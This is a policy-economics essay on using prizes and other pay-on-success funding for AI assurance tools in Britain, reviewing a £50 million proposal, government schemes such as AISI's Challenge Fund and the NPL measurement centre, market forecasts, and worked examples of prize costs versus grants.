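# Pull funding for AI assurance technology: paying only when a technical challenge is met

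## AI assurance technology and the idea of paying for results

Pull funding is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only when someone delivers a stated result. Prizes are its best-known form. AI assurance technology is the software, hardware and services that let organisations check or reduce the risks of AI systems, and much of it cannot yet be bought. In July 2024, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using pull funding for this technology. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) recommended that the British government put £50 million into payouts for teams that solve set problems in AI assurance.

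The recommendation makes sense only if firms, left to themselves, would build too few of these tools or build them too late.

### What counts as assurance technology

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) defines it in almost the same words in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), its first survey of the British market for such work. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for instance, needs evidence that the system will perform on the hospital's own patients as the vendor promises. Someone has to gather that evidence, judge it and report it in terms the hospital can use. The methods include benchmarking (scoring a system on a fixed set of tasks), red teaming (attacking it to find its failures), audits and certificates. Dias explains in *Closing the AI Assurance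 Divide* that either the developer or an outsider can apply these methods. The outsider may be a paid auditing firm or an independent body such as a university.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took their definition of AI assurance technology from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm. It covers tools that make a system safer as well as tools that measure how safe it is. They also include technologies that are in their infancy or that nobody has built, and contrast this with DSIT's "portfolio of AI assurance techniques", which lists methods already in use. They sort the field into five categories.

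| Category | What the tools do | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Bring an AI system's behaviour into line with its developers' goals | Small systems that researchers build to misbehave in a known way, so that they can try out a proposed fix |
| Security | Keep intruders from stealing, misusing or disrupting AI systems | An AI firewall, which screens what goes into and comes out of a model and blocks attempts to hijack it |
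| Auditing | Evaluate risks and check compliance with rules | A privacy-preserving model check, which proves a fact about a model without exposing private data |
| Risk management | Help a company, government or third party oversee how people train and use AI | Monitoring software that records a working model's inputs, internal states and decisions, so that engineers notice odd behaviour |
| Authentication | Identify AI-generated content and AI agents | An ID that tells a website it is dealing with an AI agent |

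Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways single out the auditing tool for a possible £10 million prize. Suppose a company has trained a medical chatbot, and a regulator wants to know whether the training data included patient records. The regulator can take the company's word for it or ask to see the data, but the company has reasons to refuse. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists reasons such as commercial confidentiality and the fear that sharing too much would put the system's security at risk. With a privacy-preserving check, the company would test its own data and hand over a proof that it contained no patient records, which the regulator could verify without seeing the data.

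Tools like this would fill a gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of confidence that an audit of a leading AI company could give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and called on governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the research needed to reach them.

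### Why firms may build too few of these tools

A start-up deciding whether to spend three years developing a model check would first want to know who will have to use one, and that is hard to find out. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list uncertainty about future regulation first among the obstacles. DSIT's research supports this, with 43% of the 1,347 business leaders surveyed reporting a limited understanding of the rules in Britain and abroad. Law can create demand for assurance. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, document incidents and protect them from attack. But the protection it requires is "an adequate level of cybersecurity", which is too vague for an engineer to turn into a product specification.

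The start-up also has to guess which technical problem is worth solving. Technical standards for AI are still under development, so the makers of assurance tools do not know what their products will have to measure, and buyers cannot easily tell a good tool from a bad one. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, examined a set of AI governance tools and found that about 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so a firm earns nothing more for doing the harder work. Outside firms are also at a disadvantage because they need access to models that only the developers hold. DSIT suggests this may help explain why AI developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain, at an estimated 225 firms out of 524.

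Another problem is weak demand. According to DSIT, most organisations that buy assurance today do so to protect their reputation, and may not see its other benefits. In DSIT's survey, 98% of business leaders knew what a risk assessment was, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming. Demand is patchy even in defence and security, where a failure could kill people. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that confusion over what was on offer, a lack of money and slow procurement held buyers back.

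A sceptic could reply that every young market looks like this, and that investors lose little by waiting a few years while rules settle, standards appear and customers learn. DSIT's own numbers give this some support. It counted 84 specialised assurance companies in Britain, where a 2023 government study had found 17. Different methods may account for part of the rise, but the figures make it hard to conclude that private money is staying away.

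The better argument for public money is that much of the benefit of an assurance tool goes to people who do not buy it. Suppose a model check would cost £10 million to develop, AI companies would pay £6 million in total to use it, and patients, hospitals and insurers would gain £15 million from knowing which models are safe to rely on. (The numbers are invented.) The tool would be worth £21 million in total, more than twice its cost, but the firm that built it would lose £4 million. So no firm builds it, and waiting for the market to mature does not help, because the patients will not become customers. A payout of a little over £4 million would make the tool worth building if the firm were certain to succeed. If the firm might fail, the payout would have to be larger.

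Economists call such a benefit a positive externality. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a study commissioned by DSIT, Frontier Economics names it as one of four barriers in this market, along with information asymmetries (such as buyers' trouble judging quality), uncertainty about the AI market itself, and coordination failure. Brundage and colleagues similarly observe that, with the most advanced systems, users, insurers, investors and policymakers get the benefits and bear the risks of outcomes they can do little to examine or contest. DSIT adds that developers who check their own systems may be willing to run different risks from the people who use them, and may therefore misjudge how much to spend on checking.

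The size of the externality is still an open question. Frontier Economics identified its four barriers from the characteristics of the market and economic theory, which are weaker evidence than a measurement. The externality also probably varies by tool. A company has good reason to pay for a firewall, which mostly protects the company itself, but less reason to pay for a model check, which mostly reassures other people.

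### Push funding and pull funding

Governments usually support research by choosing a team and paying it to work. The Center for Global Development's *case for more pull financing* calls this "push" financing and describes it as a bet on specific innovators. If DSIT wanted a privacy-preserving model check, it could give a promising university group a £10 million grant. The group would receive the money whether or not the check worked.

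Under pull funding, DSIT would instead publish a description of what the check must do and promise £10 million for success. Anyone could try, at their own expense. If nobody succeeded, DSIT would pay only the cost of running the scheme. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) observe in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that ways of funding research differ in who carries the risk, who makes the decisions and how strong the incentive is. A grant leaves most of the risk of failure with the funder, whereas a payout on success moves that risk to the people doing the work and lets them decide how to do it.

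Pull funding also requires the funder to define success in advance, which a grant does not. One of the first questions Clancy and colleagues want policymakers to answer is whether anyone can specify what a successful solution would be. "Improve the auditing of AI models" could be the title of a research grant, but it is too vague to determine whether someone has earned a prize. The payment trigger is the written condition that must be met before the funder pays, together with the test for that condition.

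Three forms of pull funding come up most often, and the same £10 million could pay for any of them.

- A prize is a lump sum. DSIT would pay the whole £10 million to the first team whose check proved, to a set standard, that a model's training data contained no patient records.
- Milestone payments divide the sum among intermediate results. A team might receive £2 million for a check that works on a small model, £3 million for one that works on a full-sized commercial model, and £5 million when an independent auditor has used it at a real company.
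- An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, provided that it meets a specification. DSIT might promise £50,000 towards each of the first 200 checks that auditors carry out. The developer would then earn nothing from a tool that worked in the laboratory and that no auditor wanted.

Any of these would address one of the start-up's obstacles by supplying a paying customer where there is none today. The choice of task would also show firms which technical problem the government thinks worth solving. A payout cannot settle the rules, so Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways pair theirs with a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards.

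### How large the market is

Arguments for public support often begin with the size of the market, but published figures vary widely. Frontier Economics estimated that assurance activities contribute £1.01 billion to the British economy, a figure that the government gives for 2024. This is gross value added, meaning the value of what firms produce less the cost of what they buy in. It includes consulting and training as well as technical tools, so the market for assurance technology alone must be smaller. DSIT also reports that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion a year more than suppliers now take in. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so it indicates room for growth but gives little idea of how much.

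The government has published two different forecasts for the size of the AI assurance market in 2035. In November 2024, Frontier Economics forecast £6.53 billion, assuming that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years (roughly 18.5% a year from 2024), even if many of today's barriers persist. The UK government roadmap of September 2025 forecasts over £18.8 billion, or growth of about 30% a year, if barriers to the wider adoption of AI come down. The second forecast is therefore better read as a hope about AI adoption than as a correction of the first. The roadmap presents £18.8 billion as a minimum, but a ministerial statement to Parliament on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), presents it as a maximum ("as much as" £18.8 billion).

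The most widely repeated estimate, from modelling by Juniper Ventures, is that the global market for AI assurance will be worth $276 billion by 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use it to suggest that British firms could earn almost $24 billion a year by then, if they won the same share that Britain had of the cybersecurity market in 2022, around 8.5%. Karner and colleagues also give the $276 billion figure, but they cite Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways for it, so it is not independent evidence. DNV, which has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, says that Juniper invests only in AI assurance. Juniper may well know this market better than anyone, but it also gains when other people believe that the market will be huge.

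Juniper's forecast of $276 billion by 2030 looks doubtful even on its own figures. It starts from a global market of $1.6 billion in 2023, so the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. The starting figure also looks odd beside the British estimate of £1.01 billion, or about $1.3 billion, which would make Britain most of the world market. The two studies must be counting different things, so their figures can't be used to calculate Britain's share.

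Forecasts for AI security, one of the five categories, are far lower. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects the market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, projects nearly $8 billion for AI systems security in 2030, as reported in ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Neither forecast contradicts Juniper's, since neither covers the other categories, such as alignment and auditing. But if Dell'Oro and Juniper are both about right, everything outside Dell'Oro's definition would have to be worth more than thirty times as much as AI systems security, which is hard to believe.

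A very large forecast also weakens the case for public money. If assurance tools will soon be a $276 billion business, investors hardly need DSIT's help to fund them. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways answer that the problem is timing. Demand is weak now, payouts would create momentum while it grows, and a country that moved early could take a larger share of the market. This answer is coherent, but it makes the eventual size of the market a poor guide to what the government should offer. The right payout depends on the gap between what a particular tool costs to develop and what its maker can expect to earn by selling it, and for a firewall it may be zero. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* warns that serious innovators will not enter if the payout is too small, and that the funder will overpay if it is too large.

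## The £50 million British proposal and what has been funded since

DSIT has to choose a technology to pay for before it can set the payout. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways left that choice to the government. They listed about thirty candidates, from tamper-proof casings for chips to IDs for AI agents, and described how officials could choose among them, fund early work and then pay for results.

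### What the proposal asked for

A group of officials from DSIT's AI policy directorate, the Department for Business and Trade, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would first decide which assurance technologies mattered most. AISI, the part of DSIT that tests advanced AI models (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), would provide technical advice. DSIT would then commission a study of what was holding each technology back. A technology that needed a scientific advance would call for a different form of pull funding from one that already worked in the laboratory but had no customers. The study would also compare Britain's position with that of competitors such as the United States, the EU and China.

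AISI would spend £10 million of its existing budget on seed grants, a form of push funding, for technologies that needed more testing before anyone could build a prototype. Researchers and companies would also get free use of public computing power. DSIT would put an initial £50 million into payouts for whoever solved the chosen problems. A new team of AI specialists, economists and contract experts would run the scheme. If the first round went well, DSIT would consider a second.

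Meanwhile, the government would follow a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards for AI risk assessment, safety and security. Companies would have to meet them only where the risks were significant, as with AI used in critical national infrastructure. Until then, government departments would include assurance standards in their own purchasing rules. Britain would also seek an agreement on standards with the US Department of Commerce and the EU's AI Office, because companies would choose their tools largely to satisfy American and European rules. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare this with climate policy, where emissions standards led British firms to invest in cleaner technology. The payouts would give assurance firms a reason to start work before the standards created demand.

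### The £10 million prize and the case for value for money

The proposal gives one example of a payout, a £10 million prize for privacy-preserving model checks. A winning technique might prove that a chatbot's training data contained no sensitive information, or that its developers built it with certain safeguards. These are separate engineering problems, and solving one might not help with the other. DSIT would have to specify which fact to prove, and for what kind of model, before anyone could tell who had won. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say that payouts must be "priced correctly" to attract firms, but do not explain how they arrived at £10 million.

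Their main argument for value for money is that DSIT would pay only for success. They also argue that a prize can attract more money than it costs, citing NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which awarded $2 million and, by their account, led to $20 million of investment. That figure doesn't measure what the investment achieved, and some people might have spent the money anyway. One contest for rocket builders is also weak evidence about software for checking AI models.

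Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want philanthropists and investors to share the cost so that the public money goes further. For example, a donor might contribute at least £500,000 towards a £1 million prize. They point out that governments and private donors have jointly funded an advance market commitment before, for pneumococcal vaccines. Donors may not care as much about model checks as about vaccines.

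Another argument for the scheme is that research and development counts as investment under most British parties' spending rules, so a government could borrow to pay for it. This might make the £50 million easier to find, but it doesn't affect whether the scheme would be worth the money. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways concede that they cannot guarantee the payouts would go to small firms, some of which may be unable to pay for the work upfront.

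### What the government has paid for instead

The government has not set up the £50 million programme. It has committed to buy AI chips, but has made no similar commitment for assurance tools. Its main assurance schemes since 2024 have been research grants, a contract for a measurement centre and a competition for development contracts. Their published terms do not make payment depend on a technical result.

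The grants came first, in March 2025, when AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes it as AISI's first grant fund. Researchers could apply for up to £200,000 to work on problems such as preventing AI misuse, protecting critical systems from failure, and keeping people in control of autonomous systems. At that maximum, the fund would cover 25 projects.

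The "challenge statement" in the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* invited proposals on the institute's priority research areas. Despite the fund's name, researchers did not have to meet a target. AISI chose which proposals to fund before the research was done, judging them on their likely impact and giving priority to work that would not happen without the grant.

AISI also decided to pay researchers monthly in arrears instead of at the end of a project, to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. This matters for prize design because if some teams struggle to wait until the end of a £200,000 project for money they are sure to get, they will find it harder still to wait for a prize they may never win.

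The Challenge Fund was also a poor substitute for the seed grants in the 2024 proposal, which would have been open to companies. The fund accepted applications from any country, but only from universities, research bodies and non-profit organisations. Applications closed on 1 August 2025 (AI Security Institute, 2025). AISI could probably have afforded more. Its settlement in the 2025 Spending Review was £240 million, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and £10 million in seed grants would have been about 4% of that.

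### The funding round that seems never to have opened

A second scheme looked more promising for start-ups. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI. It said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026. The government repeated the promise in a press release the same day, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*.

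There is no sign that the round opened, and the likely reason is that the government had already committed the money. On 21 January 2026, DSIT signed a contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, gives its value as £10.5 million before VAT. NPL called the centre "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and said it would deliver on the fund's objectives. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract came out of the fund, about £500,000 remained for everyone else. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the entire fund.

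Ministers have not explained how the figures for the fund and the centre relate. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to support innovation in AI assurance. The reply of 3 March, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), mentioned the NPL centre but not the fund. In a written answer of 10 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister listed the fund and the centre as though they were separate, and gave no opening date for applications.

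By late July, after the promised spring had passed, an OECD analyst had updated the fund's entry in the organisation's policy database. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the fund as active and says that it will support research, pilot projects and prototypes, but does not mention a call for applications. A small funding round might have gone unnoticed, but the simplest explanation is that the fund, which was meant for many applicants, became a contract with a single organisation.

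DSIT awarded that contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons only NPL could do the work. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. The notice does not specify when DSIT will pay, but it lists the yearly indicators DSIT will use to judge performance. NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events a year. Over the whole contract, it must also take part in at least three joint research projects or industry events and run a few training or outreach sessions. NPL could meet all of these targets without developing any test that an auditor could use.

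The centre's official purpose is more ambitious than its indicators, and includes speeding up work on testing tools and helping companies validate new assurance products. There is also a good argument for funding measurement first, because a funder can't pay for a result without a reliable way to measure it. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains why this is difficult with AI. A test may show how a system performed on one set of data, but a buyer also needs to know the conditions of the test, how uncertain the result is, and whether it applies to the buyer's own data and staff. If NPL finds good ways to answer those questions, DSIT could use them to write payment triggers.

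That will take some time. In September 2026 NPL was still collecting evidence on which testing problems the centre should address first, and its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the opening event for 10 November.

### The government as a customer

The newest scheme comes closest to pull funding because it makes the government a customer. On 31 August 2026, Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies, opened the first four competitions under its R&D Procurement Scheme, which has a lifetime budget of up to £100 million. Three of the competitions cover NHS productivity, defence and efficient computing, and have little to do with assurance. The fourth, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, concerns the security of AI agents.

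Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks firms for an "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated risk management approach" that would help, for example, a bank's head of security decide whether an AI agent may pay invoices without a person checking them. At present, that decision is largely guesswork. Firms can also propose ways to make the agents themselves less risky, through better design, monitoring and controls.

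According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), contracts will range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most around £1–3 million. The money pays for developing a product and trying it out with public-sector users, and the firm keeps the intellectual property. A small company with a real cash-flow problem may get some money upfront.

A start-up would find these terms much easier than those of a prize because the government carries more of the risk. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, officials and independent experts will compare applications against published criteria. The winners then begin their projects. Under an advance market commitment, by contrast, Sovereign AI would pay nothing until a finished product met its specification.

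The agent challenge could not trigger payment as written, because it sets no threshold for success. Sovereign AI does not say, for example, what share of dangerous agents a firm's method must catch, or how many safe ones it may wrongly reject. An individual contract might still link some instalments to deliverables, but these can be reports or demonstrations, which a firm can produce without solving the problem.

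Sovereign AI may have good reasons for this. If the National Cyber Security Centre does not yet know what a good method looks like, it could choose the wrong threshold, and firms would then work hard to meet it. A development contract lets both sides learn as they go. But the government may pay £3 million and learn only that the method does not work.

Sovereign AI also runs a grant programme for building shared assets, such as datasets, and includes AI trust and assurance among the eligible fields. Its rules are almost the reverse of pull funding. Sovereign AI will pay towards the cost of creating an asset, but only for costs incurred after it awards the grant, whereas a prize-winner incurs nearly all costs before the award.

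### Whether regulation makes a subsidy unnecessary

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted both payouts and mandatory standards, but the standards may weaken the case for the payouts. If the law requires AI companies to buy assurance, assurance firms will have customers to pay them, so taxpayers won't need to.

This objection is stronger now than it was in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so it would willingly spend a few million on a tool that could show the Commission that it had complied.

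Demand is growing in the United States too. The White House says six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

Some demand for assurance does not depend on governments. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, and that insurers consider it when they decide what to cover. techUK is a trade association with assurance firms among its members, so it has an interest in describing the market as healthy. But it also says, against that interest, that the profession cannot yet meet this demand credibly.

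A new law can change the payout a tool needs. Take the invented model check that would lose its maker £4 million, and assume again that the work is certain to succeed. Suppose a new law would double sales from £6 million to £12 million, which is more than the £10 million cost of development. If the firm is certain the law will pass, it will build the check without any help. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it expects average sales of £9 million, and a payout of a little over £1 million is enough. If DSIT promised £4 million and the law then passed, DSIT would have wasted the money.

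So DSIT should check what the law is about to require before it offers a payout. A payout may be unnecessary for tools that already exist and that companies will soon have to buy.

It is different for tools that nobody has built, because a company that must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 will hire one who uses today's methods. The White House's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Brundage and colleagues judged at the start of 2026 that the two most demanding levels of audit were not yet feasible, and a duty to hire an auditor does not make them feasible. The audited company may even prefer a less thorough audit, because it is paying.

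A law would create demand for the model check only if it required the kind of proof the check provides, and lawmakers can hardly require a proof that nobody knows how to produce. A payout could solve this problem by rewarding the first team to make the check work. Regulators could then require the check, and later sales would need no subsidy. On this view, the payout should come before the rule, which is roughly the order Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had in mind.

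Britain has not kept to the other half of their plan. The government's 2025 roadmap aims to build an assurance profession and does not lead to mandatory standards for AI companies. The consortium behind that work, which began in June 2026, will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from clients. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. They write that in autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI took 17 days to regain access.

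Most of the new legal pressure on AI companies therefore comes from abroad, and it does not particularly favour British suppliers. An American company that needs an auditor in a hurry may well choose an American one. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways hoped to reduce this problem by getting the EU to recognise British organisations as assessors of high-risk AI systems under Article 39 of its AI Act.

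Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using government purchasing to create domestic demand. AISI would help set requirements for assurance in areas such as critical national infrastructure, the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them, and departments would buy from those firms. They think AISI should do this rather than become a research funder, which conflicts with the 2024 plan to fund seed grants from AISI's budget.

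Their scheme would need no prize money and would give British firms a steadier income than a prize could. It would work best for services that firms can already provide. If AISI set requirements that no firm could meet, there would be nobody to certify, and departments would have nothing to buy until someone funded the missing research.

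## What paying on success costs compared with a grant

Suppose DSIT wants a working privacy-preserving model check and knows of four teams that could try to build one. Each team would have to spend £1 million and would have a 25% chance of success (these numbers are invented). DSIT could give each team a £1 million grant, or it could publish a target and promise a prize to a team that meets it.

With grants, DSIT spends £4 million at the start, and the teams use it to pay their staff and rent computing power. Three years later DSIT may have several working checks, one or none, and it has spent £4 million in every case. With a prize, the teams have to raise the £4 million themselves, from savings, investors or lenders. If all four fail, they lose their money and DSIT pays only for running the contest. If at least one succeeds, DSIT also pays the winner.

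The prize gives the teams a reason to work on what DSIT wants. Once a team has a grant, DSIT can't easily see how hard the team is working on the model check, and the researchers may prefer a related problem that would make better journal articles. Economists call this moral hazard. Clancy and colleagues point out that a funder can avoid it by paying for the result instead of the work.

A prize also helps with adverse selection, the risk of funding weak teams because applicants know their own ability better than the funder does. A weak team loses little by applying for a grant, and it may write an excellent proposal. Entering a prize contest would put £1 million of its own money at risk, which gives it a good reason to stay out. An overconfident team may still enter, but DSIT pays nothing if it fails.

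### When a team will enter

A team that cares only about its average result will enter if

q × R ÷ (1 + r)^t ≥ C

where q is its chance of winning, R is the prize, r is its yearly cost of capital, t is the number of years until payment, and C is what it has to spend. The cost of capital is the return that investors or lenders demand for their money. At 20% a year, a team that raises £1 million today must give its backers £1.728 million in three years, so it values a distant prize at much less than its face value.

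A team's chance of winning is lower than its chance of building a working check, because a rival may succeed too. Suppose DSIT draws one winner at random from the successful teams, although a real contest would more often pay whoever finished first. The chance that all four teams fail is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%. The teams are equally good, so each has a quarter of that chance of winning, or about 17%. With those odds, a 20% annual cost of capital and payment after three years, a team will spend £1 million only if the prize is at least £10.1 million.

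A prize discourages weak entrants. By the same formula, a team with a 10% chance of building the check, facing three rivals with a 25% chance each, would have about a 7% chance of winning. The prize would be worth £400,000 to it today, much less than the £1 million it would have to spend. If a good team let its researchers drift onto other problems and its chance of building the check fell from 25% to 10%, the prize would be worth £600,000 less to it.

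Clancy and colleagues include in R the reputation a winner gains and the value of any property rights it keeps, so the prize itself can be smaller. If the winner could expect £3 million in profit from selling the check, a prize of £7.1 million would be enough. But q has to include the chance that the funder will pay. If the teams thought there was a one-in-five chance that DSIT would find an excuse to refuse, the prize would have to rise to £12.6 million.

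### The bill for the same four teams

DSIT has a 68% chance of paying £10.1 million, so its expected payout is £6.9 million. The teams spend £4 million between them and need 1.728 times that back to satisfy their investors, which also comes to £6.9 million. So if the prize is just large enough to attract the teams, DSIT should expect to repay everything they spend, including the losers' costs, plus the high return their investors require over three years.

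DSIT would pay this money in three years, and the government counts future money as worth less than money today. The Treasury cut its standard discount rate from 3.5% a year to 3% in 2026 (University of York, 2026). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent study that recommended the cut, splits the new rate into 2% for the passage of time and 1% for risk. At 3%, the expected payout is worth £6.3 million today, compared with £6.2 million at the old rate. The review also recommends a rate of 1.5% for schemes that are most valuable in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics. If the Treasury put AI assurance in that group, the expected payout would be worth £6.6 million today.

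The prize therefore costs about 58% more than £4 million in grants, which is worthwhile only if it makes success more likely. It could, because with grants DSIT might choose worse teams, or the teams might work less hard. The prize is cheaper per success if each grant-funded team would have less than about a 13% chance of success, compared with 25% for each team competing for the prize.

That break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

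| Assumption | Prize needed | Expected payout in today's money | Prize is cheaper per success if each grant-funded team's chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £10.1 million | £6.3 million | 13% |
| Capital costs 10% a year instead of 20% | £7.8 million | £4.9 million | 19% |
| DSIT pays after one year instead of three | £7.0 million | £4.7 million | 20% |
| Teams dislike risk and want an average return 50% higher | £15.2 million | £9.5 million | 8% |

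Whether a prize is better value than grants therefore depends on how much worse the grant-funded teams would do. In the original example, they would have to be about half as likely to succeed as the prize teams for the prize to be better value. This could easily happen if DSIT chose badly among dozens of unfamiliar start-ups, but it is less likely if there are only four serious teams and DSIT's staff know them all. Clancy and colleagues recommend grants and contracts when a funder can identify the most capable team, partly because the funder then doesn't have to compensate firms for the risk of losing a competition. Maurer and Scotchmer similarly argue in *Procuring Knowledge* that ways of paying for research can be compared only within a particular setting.

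### Duplicated work and secrecy

There is a 26% chance that two or more of the four teams succeed, which would give DSIT more working checks than it needs. Four simultaneous grants would have the same drawback, but with grants DSIT could ask the teams to try different approaches, or fund one team at a time and stop at the first success. Funding one team at a time would cost £2.7 million on average for the same 68% chance of success, although it might take twelve years. With an open prize, DSIT does not control how many teams enter or what they try.

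Extra teams add less than they seem to when their approaches can fail for the same reason. Suppose all four teams rely on the same kind of cryptographic proof, which may be too slow for full-sized commercial models. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of getting a working check is 25%, the same as with one team. Clancy and colleagues warn that a funder in this position may believe it has spread its risk when it is still depending on one approach. They suggest choosing a few truly different approaches, which is hard to do with a prize that anyone can enter.

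Prizes also discourage researchers from sharing what they learn. Suppose one team discovers early that a popular technique doesn't work. If it told its three rivals, they would stop wasting time on it, and each one's chance of success might rise from 25% to 35%. The chance that at least one team succeeds would then rise from 68% to 79%, which is what DSIT wants. But sharing the finding would cut the team's own chance of winning from 17% to under 15%, and its expected winnings by about £140,000. So it says nothing, and the other teams have to discover the problem themselves.

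In the July 2026 blog post *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided the team shares them. In this example, a payment of £150,000 for publishing the dead end would be enough. That would be good value for DSIT, but its staff would have to judge which failures were useful, and a team could present a trivial failure as a discovery. A research grant can more simply require publication, though a company that hopes to sell the tool may still publish as little as it can.

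### Whether small firms would enter

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected start-ups to be more likely than large companies to compete for the £50 million. They observed that the field was mostly start-ups, such as Mindgard and Holistic AI, and that much of the expertise came from university departments. They also thought that a large firm such as Deloitte would be reluctant to move staff from reliable business to research that might not pay off, whereas a start-up must take risks to grow.

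These are good reasons to think start-ups would want to enter, but they don't show that start-ups could afford to. Clancy and colleagues argue that delayed payment can exclude capable teams that are short of cash, and that these may be the teams most likely to succeed. A prize can then lower the overall chance of success even if it makes the remaining teams work harder.

The cost of capital can determine who enters. With four equal entrants, a company that can raise money at 10% a year needs a prize of £7.8 million, whereas a start-up whose investors want 30% needs £12.9 million. If DSIT offered £10.1 million, the company would expect a healthy profit and the start-up a loss. The start-up might also find no investors at any price, because investors would have to judge its chance of winning and may be no better at that than DSIT.

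Clancy and colleagues' argument is general, and nobody has measured how many assurance firms a delayed payment would exclude. Still, their argument is consistent with the cash-flow problems that led AISI to pay its grant-holders monthly. Specialist start-ups also dominate the field less than Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggested, since AI developers are the largest group of suppliers. Some of those developers are presumably small, but others already have the staff and computers they would need.

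For a project that costs £1 million and takes three years, the financing problem seems more important. A prize with no money upfront would probably attract large firms and well-funded start-ups. If the government wants to help small companies, a prize alone is a poor way to do it.

Potential entrants face obstacles other than money. Austin, a commenter on the forum version of Delaney's post, argued that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and reducing what they sacrifice to take part. Austin thought a modest book-review contest had done more to find talent than some essay contests with large prizes. An essay takes a few weekends to write, so a small reward can be enough. A company would need much more than fast feedback to spend £1 million on engineering, but anything that reduces C or shortens t reduces the prize that DSIT has to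 offer.

### Whether the funder gains by paying later

Delaney argues that if investment returns are very high, a funder should prefer paying a prize later to paying grants now, and that this could more than double what the money achieves. Delaney has in mind philanthropists who made their money in AI. Suppose one of them has £4 million in AI shares that grow by 50% a year. After three years, the shares would be worth £13.5 million. The four teams need an expected payout of £6.9 million, which the philanthropist could cover by setting aside about £2 million of the shares today. Funding the same research through grants would take £4 million.

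A reader of the post replied that this works only if the funder expects a higher return than the people competing for the prize. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a team than £1 million now. In the example, the teams' investors could buy the same AI shares as the philanthropist. If they also expected 50% a year, they would want the same return from the team, and the prize would have to rise to £19.7 million. The philanthropist would then need to set aside £4 million today to cover the expected payout, the same amount as the grants.

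The reader is right about teams that raise money from investors. Delaney's argument is stronger for entrants who don't think like investors, such as academics who contribute their evenings and spare computing time. It also ignores the risk that the shares will fall before anyone wins. Teams would worry about that risk. Delaney does recommend that a sponsor with a very low risk of bankruptcy hold the money.

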